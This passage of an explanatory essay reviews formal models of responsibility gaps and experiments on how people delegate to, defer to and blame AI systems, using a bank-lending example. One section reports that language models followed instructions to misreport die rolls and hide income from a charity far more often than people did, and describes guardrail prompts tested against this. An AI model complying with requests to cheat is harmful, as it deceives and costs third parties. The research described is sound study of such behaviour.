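A companion paper, *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025), similarly proves that for yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows the earlier moves, a mechanism has no gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. It follows that a yes-or-no design without diffusion has no gap either. The result fails when there is a third possible outcome, because an agent may then be able to block any one outcome without being able to guarantee any.

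### Checking a large system

The bank's tree is small enough to check by hand, but thirty people and programs that each make one yes-or-no choice can produce more than a billion combinations. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) studies systems that designers describe with a compact logical formula instead of a full tree. Each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and the formula defines which combinations of actions are acceptable. Only unacceptable combinations count as harm.

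Jiang and Naumov prove that checking such a mechanism for diffusion is Π2-complete and checking it for gaps is Π3-complete. The number is how many alternating layers of "for every" and "there is" the question contains. Ruling out a gap takes three, because it requires that for every way things can go wrong, there is an agent with an action that would have prevented the harm for every possible response by later agents. The question about diffusion takes only two. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any at its level. Nobody knows a method that answers these questions quickly for every large system, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Unexpectedly, checking that a mechanism has neither problem is also only Π2-complete.

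These results concern the hardest cases and compact descriptions. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) shows that a computer can check a fully written-out tree in time proportional to its size. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) turns the related problem of designing laws without gaps into one that has approximate methods. Still, Jiang and Naumov conclude that designers cannot rely on trying arrangements until one works. This is a reason for a bank to keep the number of separate decision-makers small.

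### Knowledge and the power to guarantee

The officer with the final say can guarantee an approval or a denial, but applicants care whether her decision is right, and she may not know who would repay. Naumov and Tao's paper on gaps describes a similar problem. Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks one. He could have picked the other, but it seems wrong to blame him when he did not know which was which. Naumov and Tao therefore also require, before blaming an agent, that the agent knew which action would prevent the outcome.

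Suppose two applications look identical to the officer, but only one of the applicants would repay. She can't make a choice that is right for both, so by this stricter standard she is not responsible for the mistake, and the design has a gap after all. If she could have told the applications apart in six minutes but not in five seconds, her lack of time now affects whether she is responsible.

The requirement that an agent could have guaranteed a different outcome is also very demanding. Naumov and Tao describe a dean who lets a committee of three decide by majority vote. No member can guarantee the result alone, so none of them is responsible, even if all three vote the same way. The dean is responsible, because the dean could have decided personally.

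In other cases the standard seems too harsh. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind hit his car and broke his neck. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so Jiang and Naumov find only the uncle counterfactually responsible. An investigator would probably ask first whether the lorry had been following too closely, but the model leaves out that earlier choice.

Frankfurt's principle is only that people are not responsible if they had no alternative. The models add the converse, that everyone who had an alternative is responsible, whether or not they neglected a duty. As Mohsen and Naumov (2026) note in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Frankfurt gave counterexamples even to the weaker principle. In one, a person willingly does wrong, unaware that someone else would have forced them to do it anyway.

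Shi adds a kind of responsibility for "seeing to it" that something happens. An agent is responsible in this sense if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that power throughout, and took the step that ruled out every alternative. The bank's model meets all three conditions when it approves an application automatically, so it is responsible and no gap remains. Shi proves that in any two-agent tree, the two kinds of responsibility together leave no gap unless the outcome was inevitable.

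### The developer and the machine

Adding the vendor to the bank's tree as the first mover changes little. No matter how the vendor trains the model, the officer can still decide a flagged application either way, so the vendor can't guarantee an approval or a denial. The vendor would escape responsibility for the zero in the empty field because the officer could have approved the loan. The standard tends to favour anyone who acts early and leaves later choices to others.

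One remedy is to ask who is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. Shi's example is Barry Beach, a prisoner in Montana whom the governor could free only if a clemency board recommended it. In 2014 legislators introduced a bill that would let the governor act alone. If the legislature had rejected it and the board had then refused clemency, nobody would have been responsible for keeping Beach in prison, even under Shi's broader definition. But the legislature would have been responsible for the gap, because it could have prevented it by passing the bill. (It did pass the bill, and the governor freed Beach in 2015.)

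Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, prove that if each of n agents acts once, in order, someone is always responsible at one of the first n levels of this kind. If the bank's managers chose the flag-and-review design when they could have given the officer the final say, they are responsible for the gap it leaves. This seems to describe what managers and developers do wrong better than saying they caused a particular refusal.

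All of these models also allow a machine to be responsible. In a footnote to their paper on gaps and diffusion, Jiang and Naumov suggest that for now, legal and moral responsibility for artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. If we only stop counting the bank's model as a responsible agent, the officer alone is responsible for denials, and still nobody is responsible for automatic approvals. But if we treat the bank as a single agent that controls both the model and the officer, it can guarantee either outcome from the start and is responsible for every decision. This is close to how vicarious liability works.

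### Adding probabilities

In Naumov and Tao's trees, an agent with a 99 percent chance of preventing a harm is no more responsible than one with no chance. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead divides responsibility by degree. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each agent adds to every possible group. In one example, an agent with an 80 percent chance of preventing the outcome bears more responsibility than one with a 40 percent chance.

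In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) require that the shares of responsibility for an outcome add up to one, that only agents who affected the outcome receive a share, and that no agent's share exceeds the probability with which it could foresee the outcome when it acted. They argue that in a feedback loop with c members, some of them people and some AI systems, there are outcomes that no member can foresee with a probability above 1 − Λ, where Λ measures the autonomy of the least autonomous AI system in the loop. The shares for such an outcome can then total at most c(1 − Λ). With three members and Λ = 0.8, they total at most 0.6, which leaves at least 0.4 of the responsibility unassigned. Once Λ exceeds 1 − 1/c, no allocation for these outcomes meets all the requirements.

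The premises are open to doubt. Under the cap on shares, a driver with epilepsy who knows there is a 5 percent chance of a seizure and a crash would bear at most 5 percent of the responsibility for the crash. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive the limit on foresight from how little the members of the loop know about one another, but a member can predict an outcome that happens nine times out of ten without knowing much about the others.

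### Diffusion as a safeguard

Naumov and Tao regard diffusion as generally undesirable, but Mohsen and Naumov treat it as a form of protection. They propose "peer k-oversight", under which at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. If one AI agent makes a mistake or goes rogue, another has a chance to prevent the harm. They prove that if any way of dividing up the decisions achieves this, so does one that uses only k agents, and that a computer can find it efficiently when it has the full graph of the decision.

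By this standard, the flag-and-review design handles denials well, because the model and the officer can each prevent a wrongful one. The mathematics is the same whether we call this diffusion or oversight. The right name depends on whether the officer checks flagged files carefully or assumes the flags were justified.

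## How people behave when a machine shares the decision

Formal models cannot predict whether the loan officer will check the files she receives. Experimenters have put people in similar positions and measured how responsible they feel, how much effort they put into checking, and how much harm results. The three do not always go together, so people who feel less responsible do not necessarily check less or do more harm.

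### Feeling responsible

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, studied how 399 people in Germany, mostly students, split money. In the simplest version, one person chose between an equal split, which gave the decider and a recipient who had no say €10 each, and an unequal split, which gave the decider €12 and the recipient €2. In a second version, two people decided at the same time, and the unequal split went ahead only if both chose it. In a third, a computer made one of the two choices. It chose the unequal split about as often as people in an earlier session had, and the participants knew this.

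Each person who shared the decision could still prevent the unequal split, since one vote against it was enough. Under the formal models' definition, everyone who voted for an unequal split was therefore responsible for it. Yet on a scale from 0 to 100, people who decided with another person rated their responsibility for the outcome about 14 points lower than people who decided alone. People who decided with a computer gave much the same ratings as those with a human partner. Kirchkamp and Strobel had expected people to feel more responsible with a computer than with a human partner, because a computer cannot share the blame.

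Behaviour changed much less. People with a human partner chose the unequal split most often and people who decided alone least often, but each group had only about 61 deciders and the differences could be due to chance. Differences in guilt could also be due to chance. The summary of the conference version, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), reported a strong effect on felt responsibility, while the summary of the journal version, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), reports none. Perhaps the first refers to the effect of sharing a decision at all and the second to the effect of the kind of partner.

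Other experiments have produced mixed results. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes people who felt less in control and less responsible when they worked with a virtual partner than when they worked alone. But they also perceived less time between their action and its result, which psychologists treat as a sign that someone feels they caused it. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people who imagined working in a bank's lending team took 7 to 10 points more responsibility for a harmful mistake when their teammate was an AI system than when it was a person. These participants only imagined the mistake, and the story left it unclear who had caused it, whereas Kirchkamp and Strobel's participants knew exactly how much their own vote counted.

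### Getting a machine to cheat

People may behave differently when they hand a task over completely. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine can do it for them. American participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

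In the first two studies, some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others used one of three methods to instruct a simple computer program to report them. Honesty rates were almost the same in both studies.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | About 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Specified which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
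| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: honest, partly dishonest, or all sixes | About 50% |
| A program that pursued a goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to most people's reluctance to see themselves, or be seen by others, as dishonest. To cheat with explicit rules, a participant has to write a rule telling the program to report a one as a six, which is hard to see as anything but lying. A participant who turns a dial towards profit never has to ask for a false report. The program works out which rolls to change, so the participant can claim to have only set a goal.

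This explanation does not account for the 20-point fall in honesty that occurred even with explicit rules. The researchers had not expected that fall, and some of the effect may come from delegation itself. They also asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt but found no clear pattern, so the moral cost is an inference from what people did.

The scoring may exaggerate the effect of the dial. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time, which is close to the actual figure. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half cheated as much as they could, which random choice would not explain. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead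 of sorting people into categories.

Participants had to delegate in the first study but could choose whether to in the second. About half chose to delegate, whichever kind of program they had. This suggests that people took advantage of the vaguer methods when they had them, but did not seek them out in order to cheat.

A bank manager who would never write a rule against lending to recent immigrants might likewise tell a model to maximise profit and not ask how. But the manager may have no idea which applicants will lose out, whereas participants in the experiment could see that any extra profit had to come from false reports. The experiment is therefore better evidence about wilful blindness than about honest failures to foresee harm.

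People often instruct AI systems in ordinary language. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for a human agent and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the rate with explicit rules. Participants did not ask the language model to cheat significantly more than they asked the human agent.

The agents themselves differed much more. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to 975 other people, who could earn a bonus by following them, and to OpenAI's GPT-4. Both nearly always followed honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93% of the time. The gap remained when each received instructions written for the other. In further tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

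In a fourth study, cheating had a more sympathetic victim, the Red Cross. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35% tax on it would go to the charity. When asked to declare nothing, human agents fully complied 26% of the time and the machine 61%. Both declared the full income in 35% of these cases, but human agents often compromised by hiding part of it, which the machine rarely did. In this study, people did ask for slightly more cheating from the machine, wanting it to declare 83% of their income on average, compared with 85% for a human agent.

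Köbis and colleagues also tested guardrails, short messages meant to stop the models from cheating. The first was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, the second was a statement that misreporting die rolls is dishonest, and the third was a ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". The researchers put each message either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's instructions. Each of the six combinations made GPT-4 mostly honest in the die-roll task. The three newer models still cheated in most cases unless the ban came at the end of the user's instructions. Putting a ban there was also the most effective method in the tax task.

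This is not very practical, because a company would have to foresee each kind of cheating and write a separate ban for it, and a dishonest user has no reason to add one. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates may not apply to current systems. The first two studies are less likely to go out of date, because they measured what people asked a simple program to do.

Even if people asked machines to cheat no more often than they ask each other to, replacing human agents with machines could still increase the harm. A bank whose clerks sometimes refuse improper instructions loses that protection if it replaces them with a system that follows such instructions.

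### Telling people they are responsible

If sharing a decision makes people feel less responsible, an obvious remedy is to remind them that the decision is theirs. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a reminder reduces automation bias. The 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, used a dashboard that rated job applicants. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants.

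The researchers had built three errors into the ratings for each job. Two applicants scored too high even though they lacked an essential qualification, and one scored too low because the dashboard did not recognise the academic title "Magister". This last error resembles the zero in the bank's empty field. Participants could find the errors only by opening pages with more detail about each applicant.

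One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems sometimes make errors and that participants should check all relevant information. A third group read instead that EU data-protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons afterwards.

The reminder appeared to work, judging by participants' own answers. When asked whether they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible, the third group averaged 3.5 on a five-point scale, against 2.6 for the group with basic instructions. But the software's record of every click showed that the third group did not spend significantly more time on the details or open significantly more pages. Nor did they choose more suitable applicants. Because the question combined feeling responsible with having checked,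 it is hard to know whether they felt more responsible or had only learned what they were supposed to say.

Warning people about errors did somewhat better. For the first job, the warned group opened about 15 of the most detailed pages on average, compared with 8 in the basic group. For the second, they spent about twice as long on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. Most other measures of checking did not differ significantly. The warned group chose no better than anyone else, but they rated their own decisions more highly than the basic group did. A warning could therefore make an officer more confident without improving her decisions.

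The task may have been too easy to show an improvement, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. Participants who opened more pages tended to choose better, but this does not prove that checking was the reason, because careful people may both check more and choose better.

Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier flight-simulator experiments in which people checked more and made better decisions when the researchers held them responsible for their overall performance or accuracy. The findings may conflict because people in a laboratory expect someone to evaluate them anyway, so a reminder adds little. Another possible reason is that responsibility improves performance when people have to answer for how they decide, but not when they answer only for the result. If so, asking the loan officer to record what she checked in each file would work better than telling her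 that every refusal is her responsibility, though the experiment did not compare the two.

### Following fair and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with people who make such decisions for a living. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. Each also received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back.

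The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI model. The "fair" kind graded applicants by age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" kind also used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in the two countries each saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. One group decided alone, another saw the fair AI's grades, and a third saw the generic AI's grades. The researchers explained that relying on the generic AI could lead to discrimination. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had worked or how much that applicant had repaid.

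Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly above chance. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, although Gaudeul and colleagues had expected them to follow the fair one more often.

This small influence was enough to change who was successful. Without AI, the professionals favoured women overall. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into a bias against women, most clearly among male professionals. The professionals also tended to favour Germans over Italians. The generic AI increased the Italians' disadvantage, and the fair AI did not remove it. A person can therefore reject much of an AI system's advice and still pass on its discrimination as well as their own.

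The professionals' own judgement did not improve the results either. For every 100 points they lent without AI, the bankers got back 109 on average, about what they would have got by choosing at random. Those with the generic AI got back 110, but would have got 120 by always following it. Those with the fair AI got back 107, but would have got 115 by always following it. A banker who cared only about earnings therefore had a reason to follow the generic AI, even though it was discriminatory. The gains from following the AI may be overstated. The conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, acknowledges that the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

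Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They distinguished their own biases from those of their employer and of society, but they saw their job as representing the employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. When fairness and the company's interests conflicted, they put the company first. They were happy to let AI analyse data, less happy to let it guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge personal qualities, which they thought they could judge better. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

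The thirteen volunteers may not represent the other 1,400, but their answers suggest why an overseer may notice discrimination and not act on it. A loan officer who believes the bank has approved the model's criteria may see overruling the model as disloyal, and giving her more time per file would not change that.

Another experiment seems to show the opposite of this reluctance to follow AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied 528 people who selected job candidates with simulated language models. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that the candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. With no AI or a neutral one, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices shifted towards the group it favoured, whether white or non-white. When it was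 severely biased, they chose its preferred candidates roughly 90% of the time.

The candidates probably explain part of the difference. Wilson and colleagues' participants saw equally qualified candidates, so the AI's recommendation could easily decide their choice. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in age, education and income, and had just written down which characteristics they preferred. They also knew from the start how the AI weighed each characteristic. The two results are compatible if people follow advice mainly when they have no strong view of their own. In-Mind's research overview, *Human oversight of AI*, likewise reports that people rely on AI both too much and too little, and sometimes introduce errors into results that were accurate or fair.

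Human review did not prevent discrimination against applicants in either experiment, whether people mostly followed the AI or often ignored it. A bank therefore has to compare the final decisions for different groups of applicants to find out whether its officer protects them from discrimination.

### Small stakes and brief tasks

A participant in the die-roll task could gain 25 cents by cheating, and one in Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment could gain €2. Köbis and colleagues point out that cheating in the die-roll task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices, so behaviour with small sums has some relevance outside the lab. But these experiments do not measure how large the effect of delegation would be when a bonus or a career is at stake. Larger rewards might tempt more people, while the risk of dismissal or prosecution might restrain them. Köbis and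 colleagues add that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

Studies that use short tasks may also underestimate automation bias. According to Kupfer and colleagues, it often occurs when people have a heavy workload and several tasks at once, and when a system has gone a long time without an error. Their participants made two selections in a quiet computer room. The bank's officer reviews eighty files a day and may have seen the model get hundreds of cases right before it wrongly refuses someone. But an officer who learns what happened to past applicants could also become better at spotting errors, and people who make twelve choices without feedback have no chance to improve in this way.

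The experiments also leave out most of the organisation. Participants had no compliance unit to rely on and no vendor to blame, and no rejected applicant could complain. Kirchkamp and Strobel's participants shared a single choice with one partner. We cannot tell from their ratings how responsible people feel when dozens of others have worked on the same system, or whether a bank and its vendor would each leave the checking to the other.

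## Whom observers and jurors blame

When a person and a machine together harm someone, people who took no part in the decision, such as colleagues, journalists or jurors, have to judge who was responsible. Researchers have studied these judgements mainly with vignettes, and the results seem to conflict. In some studies, people blame a machine more than a person for the same mistake. In others, they hold a person more responsible when the person's teammate is a machine rather than another human, or less responsible the more work the machine did.

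Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, asked people to read short stories in which either a human driver or a self-driving car makes a mistake that causes a crash. The 198 participants in the first experiment blamed the self-driving car more than the human driver, in both simple and complex situations. The second experiment, with 317 participants, added unfamiliar situations. Participants again blamed the car more than the human driver in complex and unfamiliar situations, but the result for simple ones was inconclusive.

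The gap was small on a 100-point scale, and its cause is unclear. Participants thought a machine was more likely than a person to make a mistake while driving, which counts against the idea that they blamed the machine for falling short of high expectations. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard even when they think machines drive worse.

People can also hold a person more responsible for a mistake when that person's teammate is an AI system rather than another human, as Nyilasy and colleagues found in four studies of bank lending teams with 1,801 participants. Each team paired a human with either an AI system or a second employee. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility for the team's mistake between the two members. Some imagined that they were on the team themselves, and others judged an employee.

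| Mistake | Whose share | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate | Difference | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (study 1) | Participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 | 0.24 |
| Falsified client finances (study 2) | An employee's | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | An employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 | 0.60 |
| Loans too large to repay (study 3) | Participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 | 0.52 |
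| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | An employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 | 0.40 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size d is the difference divided by the typical spread of the answers, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. (The paper also gives a mean of 65.6 and a difference of 14.2 for the falsified finances, but the lower figures fit its other statistics.) A larger share is not always the main share, since people with an AI teammate in the first study still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI system.

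Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, or how free each team member seems to be to act independently. In the second study, participants gave the human about 70 of 100 points for autonomy when the teammate was an AI system, and about 53 when it was a human colleague. Perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the difference in responsibility. The researchers found no support for the explanations that AI threatens people's sense of self-worth or that people blame AI less because it seems to lack a mind.

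The evidence for autonomy is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The same people gave both ratings in one sitting, on similar sliders, so one answer may have influenced the other. A better test would vary how much freedom the AI system has. The researchers also did not preregister their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, which leaves more room for chance findings, although chance alone is unlikely to produce the same pattern in four separate samples.

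A third result seems to contradict this one. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) gave 300 adults without legal expertise a case in which a legal recommendation gave too little weight to mitigating information. Each participant read one of three versions and rated the human reviewer and the AI system separately on seven-point scales.

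| What the AI system did | What the reviewer did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI system's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Wrote a recommendation with reasons | Could inspect the evidence and change or reject the recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Mainly checked for obvious procedural errors, then confirmed | 3.87 | 4.76 |

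Liu and Li cannot say why they left 18 of 318 candidate records out of the analysis, or which versions, if any, those people had read. So few records are unlikely to explain differences this large. A greater limitation is that the experiment changed the AI system's role and the reviewer's authority together, so it cannot show which mattered.

### What each experiment compared

Franklin and colleagues compared a machine driving alone with a person driving alone, so their result is weak evidence of how people divide responsibility within a team. Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human teammate with a machine, whereas Liu and Li kept the same human and gave the machine more of the work. All three results can be true, because a person may bear less responsibility when a machine joins them, but still more than if a colleague had joined instead.

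The result also depends on the scale. On a shared slider, one side's share can rise only if the other's falls. Suppose people consider the loan officer equally responsible in both cases, at 60 points out of 100, but would give a human colleague 60 points and an AI system only 40. Her share on the slider would be 50 percent with the colleague and 60 percent with the AI system. A gap of 10 points, about the size that Nyilasy and colleagues found, could therefore appear because people blame the AI system less than a colleague, even if they don't blame her more.

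Liu and Li used separate scales for the reviewer's and the AI system's responsibility, so the total could change. Between the versions with the least and the most AI, the reviewer's rating fell by 1.69 points and the AI system's rose by 2.77. Participants assigned more responsibility in total, rather than just moving a fixed amount from the reviewer to the AI system.

The most important difference is probably how much control the stories gave the human. Nyilasy and colleagues did not say who had done what, so participants had to guess, and their autonomy ratings suggest they assumed the human was in charge. Liu and Li described a reviewer who did little more than confirm the result. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might reverse if the AI system had broad authority or if procedures constrained the human. No single experiment has yet tested this by varying the teammate, the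 control and the scale separately.

If this explanation is right, how much people blame the bank's loan officer will depend heavily on how an inquiry describes her job. "She had the final say on every file" and "she had six minutes to confirm the model's recommendation" are both true, but the first will probably make people blame her more.

### Drivers who could not take over in time

A person can have the final say without a real chance to exercise it. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether observers take this into account. Their 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and signalled the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to, and the car crashed. In different versions, the driver had been watching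 the road, looking for a podcast, wondering what to have for dinner, reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday.

Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the situation and less able to avoid the crash, but assigned them about 10 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale than attentive drivers. There was no significant link between how able a driver seemed and how much responsibility participants assigned. The car received roughly 65 points less responsibility than the driver, and the manufacturer roughly 56 points less.

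These judgements are defensible for a driver who decided to read the news, because that driver was arguably at fault for becoming distracted, much like the driver with epilepsy who chose to drive. The same defence is weaker for a driver whose mind wandered, since Beckers and colleagues describe mind-wandering as a common result of monotonous supervision. Participants nevertheless blamed both drivers about equally. The defence does not apply to the driver who was watching the road, because that driver was not distracted.

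Beckers and colleagues also review earlier experiments, which found that people shift responsibility to the car or its manufacturer when the car has no steering wheel, pedals or other means of taking over. When the driver and the automation both fail to prevent a crash, people blame the driver more. So observers seem to care whether a person had some way to intervene, but much less about how likely it was to work. The formal models also give little weight to that likelihood. A moral crumple zone can therefore form even when observers know how little the person could have done. In Benavides v. Tesla, the jury also assigned the driver the larger share of the fault.

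### Sharing the blame with a machine

Other experiments suggest that a machine can reduce the blame a person receives. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) measured blame in money. At a German university, 149 participants each solved ten visual puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would count. For some, the agent was another participant. For the rest, it was an algorithm programmed to make mistakes as often as the participants did. A computer then picked one answer at random, and a third person received a bonus only if it was correct. That person could raise or lower the decider's pay by up to €4, and set an amount in advance for each combination of choice and result.

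Even after a wrong answer, people gave the deciders a small reward on average. Those who had relied on another person received €0.83, about the same as the €0.73 for those who had made the mistake themselves. Those who had relied on the algorithm received €1.30, compared with €0.85 for their own mistakes, a statistically significant difference.

Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to machines may help people avoid punishment, but the evidence is weak. They tested the 44-cent advantage of delegating to an algorithm and the 10-cent advantage of delegating to a person separately, and did not test whether the first was significantly larger than the second. People also paid slightly more to those who delegated to the algorithm when its answer was correct, although that difference could be due to chance. They may have slightly approved of using the algorithm whatever the result.

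Participants did not take advantage of the leniency. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, not a significant difference, and people mostly delegated when they doubted their own answers. A company that repeatedly makes such decisions and sees how customers react might learn to exploit the leniency.

Observers can hold an AI system partly responsible even when it only gives advice. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, described a driver with an AI assistant that warned of danger by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. The 746 participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. After a crash, the driver's rating was 28 points lower if the assistant had been switched on, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. Participants still rated the driver 68 points above the assistant.

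When the driver avoided the crash, participants rated the assistant 137 points higher with the system on than off, and held it and the driver about equally responsible for the good result. They therefore gave the assistant much more credit than blame. If people judge lending the same way, the bank's model could get credit for the good loans while the officer is blamed for most of the bad ones.

Participants held the assistant partly responsible even though they said they regarded it as a tool. Because this seemed odd, Longin and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 194 people, in which the warning system did not use AI. After a crash, participants did not rate the system as significantly more responsible when it was working. The driver's responsibility rating fell by 17 points, but the main analysis did not count this as significant. This experiment was much smaller than the first, so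 it is better evidence that people do not blame ordinary tools than that such tools never reduce a driver's responsibility.

Holding a machine responsible may do little for the victim. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 Americans about harm in medicine and war, and repeated the study with another 244. Participants rated their wish to punish on a scale from 0 to 3, averaging 1.42 for AI systems and robots and 2.41 for humans. Yet most doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or satisfy the wish for retribution. They also opposed letting machines own assets, without which a machine could not pay damages.

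These participants partly agree with Sparrow that punishing a machine achieves little, but they want to do it anyway. Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for the mismatch between people's desire to punish and the lack of a suitable target. Lima and colleagues found that participants also wanted to punish others who might be liable, such as the machine's manufacturer and its supervisor. They blamed the supervisor more when the machine worked under supervision and the others more when it was fully autonomous.

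### Radiologists before a mock jury

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues studied how AI affects the judgements of potential jurors. Brown's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes their 2025 experiment, in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died.

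The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants learned how often the system made mistakes.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports the 2026 experiment, which tested whether the radiologist's way of working also matters. Its 282 participants read about another case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI system had correctly flagged. The patient then received a blood thinner, which caused irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and again with the AI result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

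| Study | AI system's result | What else jurors read | Jurors siding with the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No AI mentioned | Nothing more | Just over 56% |
| 2025 | Missed the bleed | Nothing more | 50% |
| 2025 | Missed the bleed | How often its "no bleed" results were wrong | About 33% |
| 2025 | Found the bleed | Nothing more | Nearly 75% |
| 2026 | Found the bleed | The radiologist read the scan once, with AI | About 75% (106 of 142) |
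| 2026 | Found the bleed | The radiologist read the scan twice, first without AI | About 53% (74 of 140) |

Bernstein calls the increase from 56% to nearly 75% an "AI penalty". The later experiment produced almost the same figure when the radiologist read the scan once, which makes the penalty more credible. When the radiologist read the scan twice, the share fell to about the level seen with no AI, though this compares two separate groups of participants.

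Bernstein thinks people tend to imagine AI is always right, and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. This fits cases in which the AI system found the abnormality, where knowing its error rates also reduced the penalty, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. Dismissing an alarm is more reasonable if many of the system's alarms are false.

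A belief that the AI system was infallible does not explain why telling jurors its error rates also helped the radiologist when the system had missed the bleed. Jurors who held that belief should have taken the miss as a sign that nobody could have seen the bleeding, and learning that the system made mistakes should have hurt the radiologist. Instead, the share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third. Perhaps jurors who saw a low error rate concluded that a bleed the system missed must have been unusually hard to see.

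These jurors read a short summary, heard no expert witnesses and decided without deliberating together, so the percentages do not predict what real juries would do. The percentages may still matter for cases that never reach a jury. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice claims end in a settlement, and that both sides consider what a jury would probably decide when they agree on the amount.

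### The reward for deferring

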